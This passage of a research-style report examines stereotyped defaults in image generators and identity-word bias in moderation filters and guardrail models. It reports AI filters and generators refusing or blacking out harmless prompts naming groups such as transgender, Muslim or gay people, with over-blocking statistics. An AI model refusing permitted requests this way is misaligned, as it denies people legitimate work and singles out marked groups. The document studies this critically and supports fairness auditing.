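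CLIP compares whole pictures, so we can't tell from these scores whether the rich Bangladeshi person looked rich. The non-stereotypical attribute also didn't have to be the opposite of the stereotypical one, and one of the two may have been easier to draw.

### Three prompts for one scene

*IMPLICIT-Bench* avoids both problems by requesting each side of a single contrast in the same scene and checking which side appears. Its stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of paired sentences for testing language models. One pair says that Jerome, or Tom, was very fast and athletic, with the names standing for a Black and a white person. A language model turned this pair into a triplet of prompts:

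- Neutral: "A person sprinting on a track field."
- Stereotypical: "A Black person sprinting on a track field."
- Counter-stereotypical: "A White person sprinting on a track field."

The researchers obtained 4,705 candidate triplets from 5,737 sentence pairs. Qwen-Image drew every prompt three times, and two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, scored each picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (an extreme one). The researchers then calculated which way the neutral picture leaned:

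lean = |neutral − counter-stereotypical| − |neutral − stereotypical|

If the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotypical one 5 and the counter-stereotypical one 1, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotypical one. The researchers kept the 1,831 triplets whose average lean over the three rounds was positive for at least one judge.

This selection inflates the default rate. Qwen3-VL scored only about a third of the candidates as leaning towards the stereotype, so the benchmark is a collection of problem cases and its rates don't describe ordinary prompts. Chance inflates the rate further. A model that draws the stereotype half the time will draw it three times in a row in one scene out of eight, and a search through thousands of scenes will find many such runs.

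To see how much chance had affected the results, the researchers made new pictures for 300 kept and 300 rejected triplets. Qwen3-VL scored 61% of the kept triplets as leaning towards the stereotype, down from 87%, and 9% of the rejected ones, up from zero. Most of the defaults were therefore real, but the original pictures had exaggerated them.

The neutral prompts leave the attribute unstated, but they can still hint at it. Four language models could pick out the neutral prompt in 78% to 99% of triplets. However, in a sample of 300 candidates, another model found a cue for one side in 63% of the neutral prompts.

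The scene itself also affects the default. For 246 of those candidates, the researchers compared the original scene with a plain "photo of" the same subject. The default often differed between the two, even when the original scene had no obvious cue, so a mover's default in one setting may not hold in another.

Twelve student volunteers from the research group checked 100 random triplets. They recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of their judgements and rejected it in 7%. They also scored the pictures without knowing which prompt had produced each one, giving the stereotypical pictures an average of 3.8, the neutral ones 3.2 and the counter-stereotypical ones 1.6.

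The volunteers' scores correlated well with the two judges' scores (0.76 and 0.78). Agreement was closest for race, gender, occupation and age, which are relatively easy to see, and clearly weaker for the other categories. Some of the judges' errors were odd. For example, both gave a 4 to a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, apparently because of the trophies, while the volunteers gave it an average of 0.4.

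### How often explicit prompts succeed

For the main results, the researchers used a simpler test, asking a judge which of the two attributes a picture showed, if either, without saying which was the stereotype. Qwen3-VL labeled 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures as showing the stereotype and 5% as showing its opposite. A second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often, but its labels showed a similar imbalance (37% and 3.5%).

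When the prompt named an attribute, Qwen-Image drew it in 72.0% of pictures if the attribute fitted the stereotype and in 48.1% if it contradicted the stereotype. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had played no part in the selection, the rates were 61.6% and 33.0%. The table groups the scenes by how many of the same generator's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Generator | Neutral pictures with the stereotype | Stereotypical request succeeds | Counter-stereotypical request succeeds | Counter-stereotypical request returns the stereotype |
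|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0 of 3 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

In the scenes where each model's default was strongest, Qwen-Image produced a requested counter-stereotypical attribute more often than the stereotype, while Stable Diffusion 3 produced the stereotype more often than the requested attribute.

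The asymmetry held with a different judge and with new pictures. In the strongest-default scenes, Qwen-Image's success rates were 97% and 59% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 98% and 52% with new pictures for 300 of the triplets.

A stereotype can also concern who is paired with whom. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Playground 2.5. They failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife, but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Both prompts include the same two races, so a general inability to draw interracial couples can't explain the failure. The paper shows sample pictures of the failure but gives no success rate for this pair.

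### Does a strong default cause the failures?

The table establishes only a correlation, so it doesn't show that a strong default makes a generator ignore the prompt. Qwen-Image followed counter-stereotypical requests more often in scenes with the strongest defaults (54%) than in scenes without a default (39%). The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical requests grows because the success rate of stereotypical requests rises even more, from 38% to 97%.

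Part of that rise probably comes from the kind of attribute involved. Some contrasts, such as the benchmark's "smart" and "dumb" chess players, are hard to draw at all, so both requests may fail. In scenes without a default, most of the failed counter-stereotypical requests produced pictures that showed neither attribute. If all three neutral pictures show the stereotype, the generator can clearly draw it, and would probably have drawn it even without a stereotypical request.

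A fairer comparison is between the two groups in which at least one neutral picture shows the stereotype. Qwen-Image's success rate for counter-stereotypical requests is about 53% in both. But as the default gets stronger, the share of pictures with neither attribute falls from 34% to 16%, and the share with the stereotype rises from 12% to 31%. Stable Diffusion 3 has the same pattern. The strength of the default may therefore affect what appears when a request fails more than whether it succeeds. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change a generator's default for a fixed scene, for example by further training, and then repeat the request.

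The figures also cover more than identities. Occupation is the largest category, with 698 triplets, including the chess players. One triplet in the race category contrasts "impoverished" with "wealthy" Eritreans, so both of its explicit prompts name the same group. *IMPLICIT-Bench* doesn't report separate success rates for the triplets that contrast two identities, and those rates could be higher or lower than the overall figures.

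The counter-stereotypical identity is also not always the marked one. "Woman mover" specifies a marked identity, but "White person sprinting" specifies the race people usually leave unsaid. If generators learn identity words from captions, "white" could be a weaker instruction than "woman", because fewer captions use it to describe a person. Sorting the published triplets by whether the counter-stereotypical identity is marked would test this.

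### Attributes that pictures don't show

The researchers concluded that pictures were not enough to answer the question for four categories: disability, nationality, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. These categories account for 151 of the 1,831 triplets. One triplet contrasts a person with autism and one without at a birthday party, and another contrasts a gay man and a straight man painting in a studio.

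The researchers set two conditions for a usable category. Both explicit prompts should often succeed, as they would if the generator can draw both attributes and the judge can recognise them, and the judge should see one of the attributes in many of the neutral pictures. In these four categories, both explicit prompts succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. For gender, by contrast, both prompts succeeded in 53% of cases according to Qwen3-VL.

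A low default rate in these categories therefore doesn't show that a model is fair. Qwen-Image may draw only people whom most viewers would assume to be straight, but a picture of a man painting can't confirm his sexual orientation. A generator could raise its success rate by adding a symbol such as a rainbow flag, which would make the attribute visible but the picture more stereotyped. Leaving out the four categories hardly changes the main result. Qwen-Image's success rates in the strongest-default scenes remain at 97% and 54%.

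### Newer commercial generators

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 only the neutral prompts. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT Image 2 had the highest average stereotype score (3.49), followed by Qwen-Image (3.39), Stable Diffusion 3 (3.22) and Nano Banana 2 (3.16). Nano Banana 2's average isn't fully comparable because it returned no picture for 21% of the requests. When the prompt described a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four drew a white couple.

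GPT Image 2's result is notable because the researchers chose the scenes for Qwen-Image's defaults, which should have made Qwen-Image look worst. GPT Image 2 was also the best at depicting the explicit details in the prompt, which 99.6% of its pictures matched, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. Following prompts closely evidently doesn't prevent stereotyped defaults.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. InternVL3, which had no part in building the benchmark, scored a sample of the pictures about half as high, though it ranked the same two generators highest. Neither commercial system received the explicit prompts, so we don't know whether GPT Image 2 would draw the woman mover.

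### Steering the prompt's representation

A developer can try to weaken a default before the generator draws anything. One method is prompt rewriting, which some commercial products use. Another is embedding steering, which leaves the words alone and changes the lists of numbers that the text encoder makes from them. For the mover, the calculation is:

steered prompt = "a mover…" + α × ("a woman mover…" − "a man mover…")

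Each phrase stands for its numerical encoding, and α sets the strength. The subtraction removes most of what the two prompts share, such as the mover and the setting, and leaves a direction from "man" to "woman".

Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, calculated general directions for gender and race by averaging such differences over ten occupations. They then applied the gender directions to two other occupations in the generator FLUX. Carpenters changed from men to women at a strength of about 0.75, but nurses changed from women to men only at about 1.5. Sambandham and Schön consider the nurse default stronger, so this fits the idea that a stronger default takes more force to override. However, the comparison covers only two occupations, and a given strength may not have equal effects in the two directions. At strengths above about 3, the people stopped looking like carpenters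 or nurses.

A single direction works for a contrast between two groups, but not for a choice among several races. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) instead removes from the encoded prompt the information that distinguishes all the groups. Removing too much produces overly neutral people, such as men who look feminine, so *FairImagen* adds some random variation back along the removed directions. The method made the groups more balanced, but moderately reduced picture quality and how well pictures matched the prompt.

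### Repairs that know the stereotype

*IMPLICIT-Bench* tested rewriting and steering on Qwen-Image's neutral prompts. A repair can lower the stereotype score simply by ruining the scene, so the researchers combined the two concerns in one score:

S = 100 × average of [Y × (1 − b/5)]

Here b is a picture's stereotype score from 0 to 5, and Y is 1 if the picture still depicts the neutral prompt and 0 otherwise. For the mover prompt, a picture of a stereotypical male mover with a b of 4 gets 0.2, and one of a woman carrying boxes with a b of 0 gets 1. A picture of a woman in an empty field also has a b of 0, but it gets 0 because it no longer shows a move. The average of the three is 0.4, so S is 40.

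Without any repair, Qwen-Image scored 27.4. The table shows how much three of the methods changed that score, depending on the information they used about the stereotype. The first steering method used only the two attributes, such as "man" and "woman", and the second used the full explicit prompts. Both steered at a strength of 2.

| Information given to the method | Rewriting | Steering with the attributes | Steering with the explicit prompts |
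|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not tested | not tested |
| A stereotype it looked up | +2.9 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| The same, with the correct entry removed | −1.2 | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| The correct stereotype | +8.6 | +7.9 | +9.5 |

The system looked up stereotypes by searching the benchmark's own list for the entry closest in meaning to the prompt. It found the correct entry for 40% of prompts. Other entries were of little use, even on a similar subject. For example, the correct contrast for a prompt about a long-serving army commander was "intimidating" against "kind and compassionate", but with that entry removed, the system retrieved "smartly dressed" against "scruffy appearance". A real user's prompt may evoke a stereotype that isn't on any list, and the third row is the more realistic test for such prompts.

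Steering with the explicit prompts had the highest score, but only 67.5% of its pictures still depicted the prompt, compared with 80.4% for rewriting and 87.5% without any repair. Another form of steering, based on two prompts that a language model wrote for each stereotype, reduced the average stereotype score from 3.39 to 1.01. But only 23% of its pictures still showed the right scene, and S fell by 12.6 points.

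The gains are less certain than they appear in the table, partly because Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When InternVL3 scored a sample, the repairs still reduced stereotyping, but none of them significantly improved S. InternVL3's scores matched those of the human volunteers less closely than Qwen3-VL's did (a correlation of 0.46), so they deserve less weight, but the size of the improvement is still uncertain. S also rewards pictures that contradict the stereotype rather than a balanced mix, so a generator that drew every mover as a woman could score 100.

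Repairs that have to identify the stereotype themselves have had better results in other research. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) presents FairPro, which has the language model inside a generator look for demographic assumptions in each prompt and rewrite its own standing instructions to address them. It reduced demographic bias in two generators, Qwen-Image and SANA, while preserving general picture quality. This conflicts only partly with *IMPLICIT-Bench*, where rewriting without any information also reduced the stereotype score, from 3.39 to 3.01, but fewer pictures matched the prompt, which cancelled the benefit. FairPro was also tested mainly on demographic attributes, a narrower target than *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which includes intimidating commanders and smart chess players.

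For demographic attributes, a system may not need to identify the stereotype. Sambandham and Schön's method picks a gender or race direction at random for each picture, whatever the occupation. But changing one attribute can also shift another. In Luo and colleagues' tests of the image generator SDXL Turbo, women made up 51% of the people in pictures of "tennis player", but only 35% with "East Asian" added to the prompt and 22% with "South Asian" added.

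## Why would a filter react to an identity word?

A text filter may react to an identity word because most of the training examples containing that word were abusive. The word can then cause the filter to block a harmless request that also contains an ambiguous word, even if the identity word alone would not. Naming men or white people can also raise the risk of a false alarm, but users seldom need to name them, so these errors should mostly affect requests for marked identities.

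### Word lists, classifiers and guardrail models

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed word, so the C4 list removed both pornography and pages about medicine.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless text. Companies such as Google and Amazon sell classifiers as online services, and their customers often choose the threshold.

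A guardrail model is a language model, so developers can write its policy in ordinary sentences. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several designs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and gives one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma answers whether a text violates a written policy, and its score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers without a category, which makes its errors harder to trace.

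Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race, so a neutral mention of a race shouldn't count. But the model was also trained on labelled examples. Like other classifiers, it can learn from them to associate identity words with hate, and so flag a neutral mention despite the policy.

### How an identity word becomes a warning

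Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, described the problem early on in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment toxic or not. The first versions gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores.

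The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic. By the same calculation, about 6% of the comments with "heterosexual" were toxic, though only about 40 comments contained the word.

With enough harmless examples, a classifier could learn which surrounding words distinguish an insult from a description. These figures imply that the collection had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay". Treating the word itself as a sign of abuse was easier, and it gave the right answer for most comments containing the word.

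### An identity word and an ambiguous verb

A simple classifier adds up points for the words in a text and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmless sentence starts with a score of −3 and that an identity word and an ambiguous verb each add 1.5.

| The prompt contains | Score | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 5% |
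| The identity word | −1.5 | 18% |
| The ambiguous verb | −1.5 | 18% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

With a threshold of 40%, the filter blocks "shoot" and "Muslim" only in combination. It allows "shoot a portrait of a bride" and "paint a portrait of a Muslim bride" but blocks "shoot a portrait of a Muslim bride". A developer who tested the two words separately would find nothing wrong.

The 1.5 points are a modest assumption for a word like "gay", which was about 13 times as common in the toxic Wikipedia comments as in the others. A classifier that treats each word as separate evidence would add the logarithm of that ratio, about 2.55 points, and the word alone would raise the risk from 5% to 39%. Modern classifiers are neural networks that also take context into account, so a word has no fixed number of points, but they can learn the same shortcut.

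An identity word makes little difference in a sentence that is already clearly abusive. Adding 1.5 to a score of 3 raises the risk only from 95% to 99%. We should therefore expect identity words to change the risk most for harmless sentences.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found this pattern in services that companies sell to websites. Between March and August 2024, they tested services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Jigsaw's Perspective API. In one experiment, they compared scores for pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named, one marginalised and one dominant. The scores differed more for harmless sentences than for hateful ones. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Words for Latino people mostly scored slightly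 lower than those for white people, so the penalty doesn't apply to every marginalised group.

The services made different errors on explicit and implicit hate. On HateXplain, a collection of short texts by people, much of it openly hateful, they wrongly flagged between 41% (OpenAI) and 77% (Google) of the harmless texts and missed between 4% and 21% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, they missed from about a third to three quarters of the hateful sentences. One ToxiGen sentence claims that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but names no group. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

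To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers masked words and measured how the score changed. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" contributed strongly to false alarms, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass. They also read a sample of 928 false alarms. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the causes they recorded for four of the services, and 6% for Perspective. They judged 13% of Perspective's sampled "false alarms" to be hateful after all, so the labels in these collections are not perfect.

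The training data may explain much of this. When Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for neutral words for marginalised groups, 85% of the sentences they found had a hate label. A classifier trained on data like this would have few chances to learn that the words are harmless.

A filter's reaction to an identity word also depends on which filter is used. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used seven systems to score more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups, and the same sentence often got markedly different scores. Switching suppliers may therefore change which groups the filter over-blocks.

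### When the text names a majority

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) found in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* that naming a majority group can also trigger a filter, so filters do not simply penalise minorities. They tested five moderation systems on about 568,000 texts, from online comments to film and television synopses, and tagged the texts with nine identity groups. For synopses, they used age ratings to decide what a filter should allow.

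The researchers then calculated how much each identity changed the chance that a system wrongly flagged a harmless text, allowing for length, slurs and whether the text came from the collections meant for testing generative AI. The table gives the results on the same scale as the points in the bride example. "Claude" in the table refers to Anthropic's general model with a moderation prompt.

| Harmless text about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
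|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| White people | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Non-white people | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Christians | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| Other religious groups | 1.12 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Straight people | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| LGBT people | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Disabled people | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.05 |

For gender, religion and sexual orientation, all three systems penalised the marked group more. For race, they penalised the unmarked group, white people, more. One possible reason is that people seldom write "white" about someone unless race is the subject, so harmless texts that name white people may often be arguments about race. The researchers read a sample of 50 comments and posts that OpenAI's system had wrongly flagged, and 42 were about politics, which gives this explanation some support.

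These figures don't isolate the effect of the identity word, since texts about different groups also differ in other ways. On the generative AI collections, for example, OpenAI's system wrongly flagged texts about men at five times its overall rate of about 3%, but films about men may contain more violence.

Sentences that differ only in the identity term give a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's system wrongly flagged those with LGBT terms at 3.59 times its average rate for the set and those with straight terms at 1.83 times, but its rates for the other seven groups were close to zero. The company had trained the system on sentences of this kind, which probably explains the good results for most groups but makes the failure on sexual orientation more surprising. Claude did worst on terms for white people, at 5.15 times its average. Every sentence in the set names an identity, so the ratios only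 compare identity terms with one another.

Proebsting and colleagues also found that the type of false alarm varies by group. The systems tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about both LGBT and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A developer who relaxes only the hate filter would therefore leave many of the errors in place.

### What guardrail models flag on the web

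*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrail models on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms (the list used for C4), and the other two are classifiers. The guardrail models are Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. To identify the people a sentence mentions, the researchers searched for nationalities and gender terms, and looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

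| Group mentioned | Sexual word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates for ordinary mentions of each group. The researchers also tested 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, and each guardrail model labelled only between 1.5% and 4.2% of them unsafe.

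The selection also distorts the comparison between groups. In the flagged set, 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people contained a word from the sexual list, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A guardrail model that ignored identity, and flagged 70% of sentences with a listed word and 20% of the rest, would flag 58% of the transgender mentions and 44% of the cisgender ones. That 14-point gap is more than half of Qwen3Guard's actual 25-point gap. To find out how much of Qwen3Guard's gap is due to identity, the researchers would have to compare transgender and cisgender mentions in sentences with similar sexual content.

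A word list can only over-block groups whose words are on it. The list of slurs contains few against transgender people, so it flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%).

The Central American figures, which look like the most extreme bias in the study, may have more to do with the pages the sentences came from than with the region. Nearly all the sentences contained a sexual term, which suggests that many came from similar pages, such as pornography or escort advertisements, though the study doesn't describe their content. Stranisci and colleagues required at least 50 sentences but don't say how many they had. The rates for two of the other filters, 0.2% and 0.4%, imply at least about 445, so the sample isn't tiny. However, the study's confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, although many may come from the same website.

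Sexual vocabulary seems to matter for the other regions too. Across the ten regions with enough sentences, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged correlates strongly with the share that the sexual word list flagged (0.93). For example, Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7% of the East Asian mentions, and the word list flagged 82.2%. This doesn't rule out bias in the guardrail models, because they may also react too strongly to harmless sexual vocabulary.

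Two linguistics student interns read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrail models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrail models disagreed, so these percentages aren't general error rates for the systems. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but much of that agreement could be chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

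The students' task also differed from a prompt filter's, because the researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. The students recommended keeping some advertisements for sex work because removal would make sex workers less visible, and removing others because they treated people as commodities. A company could reasonably block all of these as image prompts. The students' verdicts are better evidence that the systems remove a good deal of useful text, such as medical information about warts, than of how often the systems are wrong.

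### Reclaimed slurs

The hardest cases are slurs that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. The same sentence can be friendly from one writer and hateful from another, and the text may not reveal which.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 109 sentence templates built from tweets by non-binary users, with different slurs inserted. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence was harmful, depending on who had written it. The models did worst when the sentence suggested that its author belonged to the group the slur targets. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a model catches with how often the texts it flags are harmful, were 0.24 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 also tends to be low when few of the texts are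 harmful, which was probably true here, but the models evidently failed to use the evidence about the author, which was the best clue they had.

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs for gay men, Black people or women. They asked 21 annotators from the targeted communities whether they would report each post if the writer belonged to the group, and if the writer did not. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 if the writer was Black and 0.14 if not. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. For the slur against women, its scores were slightly closer to the annotators' judgments of insiders' posts, perhaps because that word is now common in everyday speech.

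Perspective is being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models. Chance and Chang gave the same 300 posts to four guardrail or moderation models and four general-purpose ones. The models agreed poorly with the annotators' majority view, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

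WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur as harmful. The test was partly unfair, because WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots, and the study counted any "harmful" label as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so no filter could match all of them.

Rewriting the policy helps only a little. When Chance and Chang specified in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average risk score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change reduced false alarms but increased the chance of missing abuse. Definitions made the verdicts of two of the general-purpose models worse. An image prompt is often shorter than a post and probably reveals even less about its writer.

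### If identity words really do predict abuse

A sentence usually contains evidence of whether it is toxic besides any identity word in it. If the word were the only evidence, a developer would have a good argument for letting the filter react to it, because if 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic, the word is evidence of toxicity, and a filter that ignored it might let more abuse through.

Dixon and colleagues tested whether their classifier needed the shortcut to be accurate. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply the harmless uses of identity words that the training data lacked, and trained the classifier again. Its overall accuracy, measured as the chance that it would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, only fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. On test sentences that differed only in their identity word, the differences between words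 shrank by 29% for false alarms and by 16% for missed abuse. Adding the same number of random passages instead increased the differences in false alarms by 5%.

Overall accuracy can hide such a problem because each identity word is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts name a particular group, and a filter wrongly blocks 30 of those 100 and 2% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate is 2.3%. Blocking prompts that name the group at the same 2% rate as the rest would lower the overall rate to 2.0%, a difference a developer could easily overlook. But people who name the group would see their risk of being wrongly blocked fall from 30% to 2%.

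If abuse really is more common in texts containing a certain word, and nothing else in those texts separates the abusive from the harmless, a filter can equalise its false alarm rates across groups only by letting more abuse through or by blocking more harmless text about other groups. Reclaimed slurs come close to this situation, but ordinary words such as "gay" or "Muslim" do not, because developers can collect more harmless examples of them.

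How often an identity word is abusive also depends on where people use it. When Wikipedia editors argued, "gay" was often an insult. It is probably an insult far less often when people request a picture of a gay couple at breakfast, and a filter that applies the old association to image prompts will overestimate the risk.

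## How often do image systems refuse requests that name a group?

No published study gives a general refusal rate for requests that name a group. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of requests that produced no picture ranged from zero for one Google system, after retries, to 72% for DALL·E 3 on political prompts about China. Much of this variation comes from the subject of the prompts, such as politics or famous people, so the figures are weak evidence of how an identity word affects refusals. The clearest sign that it has an effect is still a small observation about DALL·E 2.

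### Identity terms in DALL·E 2

Ungless and colleagues turned captions into prompts, including one that describes a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch. DALL·E 2 accepted this prompt with "man", "woman" or "person". It refused several versions that added "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", and returned a message that the text might not be allowed.

The researchers suspect that the filter reacted to "stroking" combined with a gender identity term. They mention no DALL·E 2 refusals for the nine other templates in which they used the same terms, which suggests that neither the verb nor the identity term was enough on its own. A classifier that adds up evidence from separate words would behave this way. "Cisgender", which names the majority, had the same effect, but few people would think to include it in a prompt.

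Ungless and colleagues don't say how many versions of the request DALL·E 2 refused, or whether it refused the same version every time. The case therefore shows that an identity term can get a harmless request blocked, but not how often this happened.

### Blacked-out pictures in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an output filter that replaces any picture it classifies as unsafe with a black square. In the same study, "transgender" produced more black squares than any other identity term. A single prompt could yield three pictures and one black square, so the filter was evidently responding to the pictures, not the words. It also blacked out pictures for "A woman", for "Transgender man at a corporate event" and for a vector illustration of a Latinx person, but it let through a number of pornographic pictures, some with graphic images of genitalia.

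An output filter of this kind compares the picture with stored concepts. A model such as CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers. The developer has already turned descriptions of unwanted content into similar lists and chosen a threshold for each. The filter blocks the picture if, for any stored concept k,

similarity(picture, concept k) > threshold k

This calculation doesn't use the prompt, but the filter can still treat groups unequally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for a sexual concept is 0.25, and that harmless pictures have an average similarity to that concept of 0.18 for one group and 0.20 for another. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the filter wrongly blocks 1.0% of the first group's pictures and 4.8% of the second's. A difference too small to notice in any one picture makes false alarms almost five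 times as common. CLIP could produce such a difference if it learned a group's appearance largely from pornographic pictures.

The generators in the study produced nudity more often for trans terms than for unmarked ones, so even a perfectly accurate filter would have blacked out more of those pictures. The black squares therefore don't prove that the filter was biased against transgender people. To measure bias, the researchers would have needed to know how many of the blocked pictures were harmless.

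The cause of a refusal makes little difference to the person who typed the prompt. Ungless and colleagues didn't ask their survey respondents about blocking, but expect that most would have rejected it, because respondents repeatedly objected to being left out or associated with warnings.

### Missing pictures in a 2026 benchmark

More recently, *IMPLICIT-Bench* sent each of its 1,831 neutral prompts to two commercial systems three times. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 18 of the 5,493 requests (0.3%). Nano Banana 2 returned none for 1,165 (21.2%), concentrated in a few categories. The last category in the table combines all the remaining ones, and its rate is calculated from the published totals.

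| Category | Requests | No picture from Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,284 | 44.0% |
| Religion | 201 | 29.9% |
| Profession | 2,094 | 19.0% |
| All other categories | 1,914 | about 7% |

Neutral prompts can still name a group, since in many of the race scenes the attribute left open is something like wealth. Nano Banana 2 never returned a picture for some prompts, including "Brahmin people in a general social perception" and "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". The researchers point out that these prompts contain no slurs, sex or violence, and they attribute the refusals to combining a word for a group with a request to describe it.

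Another explanation is that some of these prompts barely describe a picture. A third prompt that never worked was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order", which names no ethnic or religious group. Nano Banana 2 can answer in text as well as in pictures, and the researchers saw it return text for race and religion prompts in its interactive interface. It may have treated "described" as a request for a description. GPT Image 2 drew nearly all the same prompts, so they can be drawn, but a system that can also answer in text may still interpret them differently. *IMPLICIT-Bench* doesn't report how many of the missing pictures came with an explicit refusal, so the rate of safety refusals could be much lower than the 21.2% rate of missing pictures.

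The profession prompts also account for about a third of the missing pictures, so a special sensitivity to race and religion can explain at most some of them. The benchmark has only neutral prompts, so we can't use it to test whether "a Black person sprinting on a track field" fails more often than "a person sprinting on a track field".

The repeated requests show that the wording matters. If every request had failed independently with a probability of 21.2%, about 17 of the 1,831 prompts would have failed three times in a row, but 245 did. Those prompts account for 735 of the missing pictures. The other 430 came from prompts that produced a picture at least once, so between 215 and 430 prompts both succeeded and failed. An audit that sent each prompt once would have misjudged many of them.

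Missing pictures can distort a comparison of stereotypes, so the researchers recommend publishing the refusal rate next to the bias score. The distortion seems small in this case. On 297 prompts for which every generator returned at least one picture, Nano Banana 2 still had a lower average stereotype score than GPT Image 2 (2.87 versus 3.29 on the 0-to-5 scale).

### Politics and famous people

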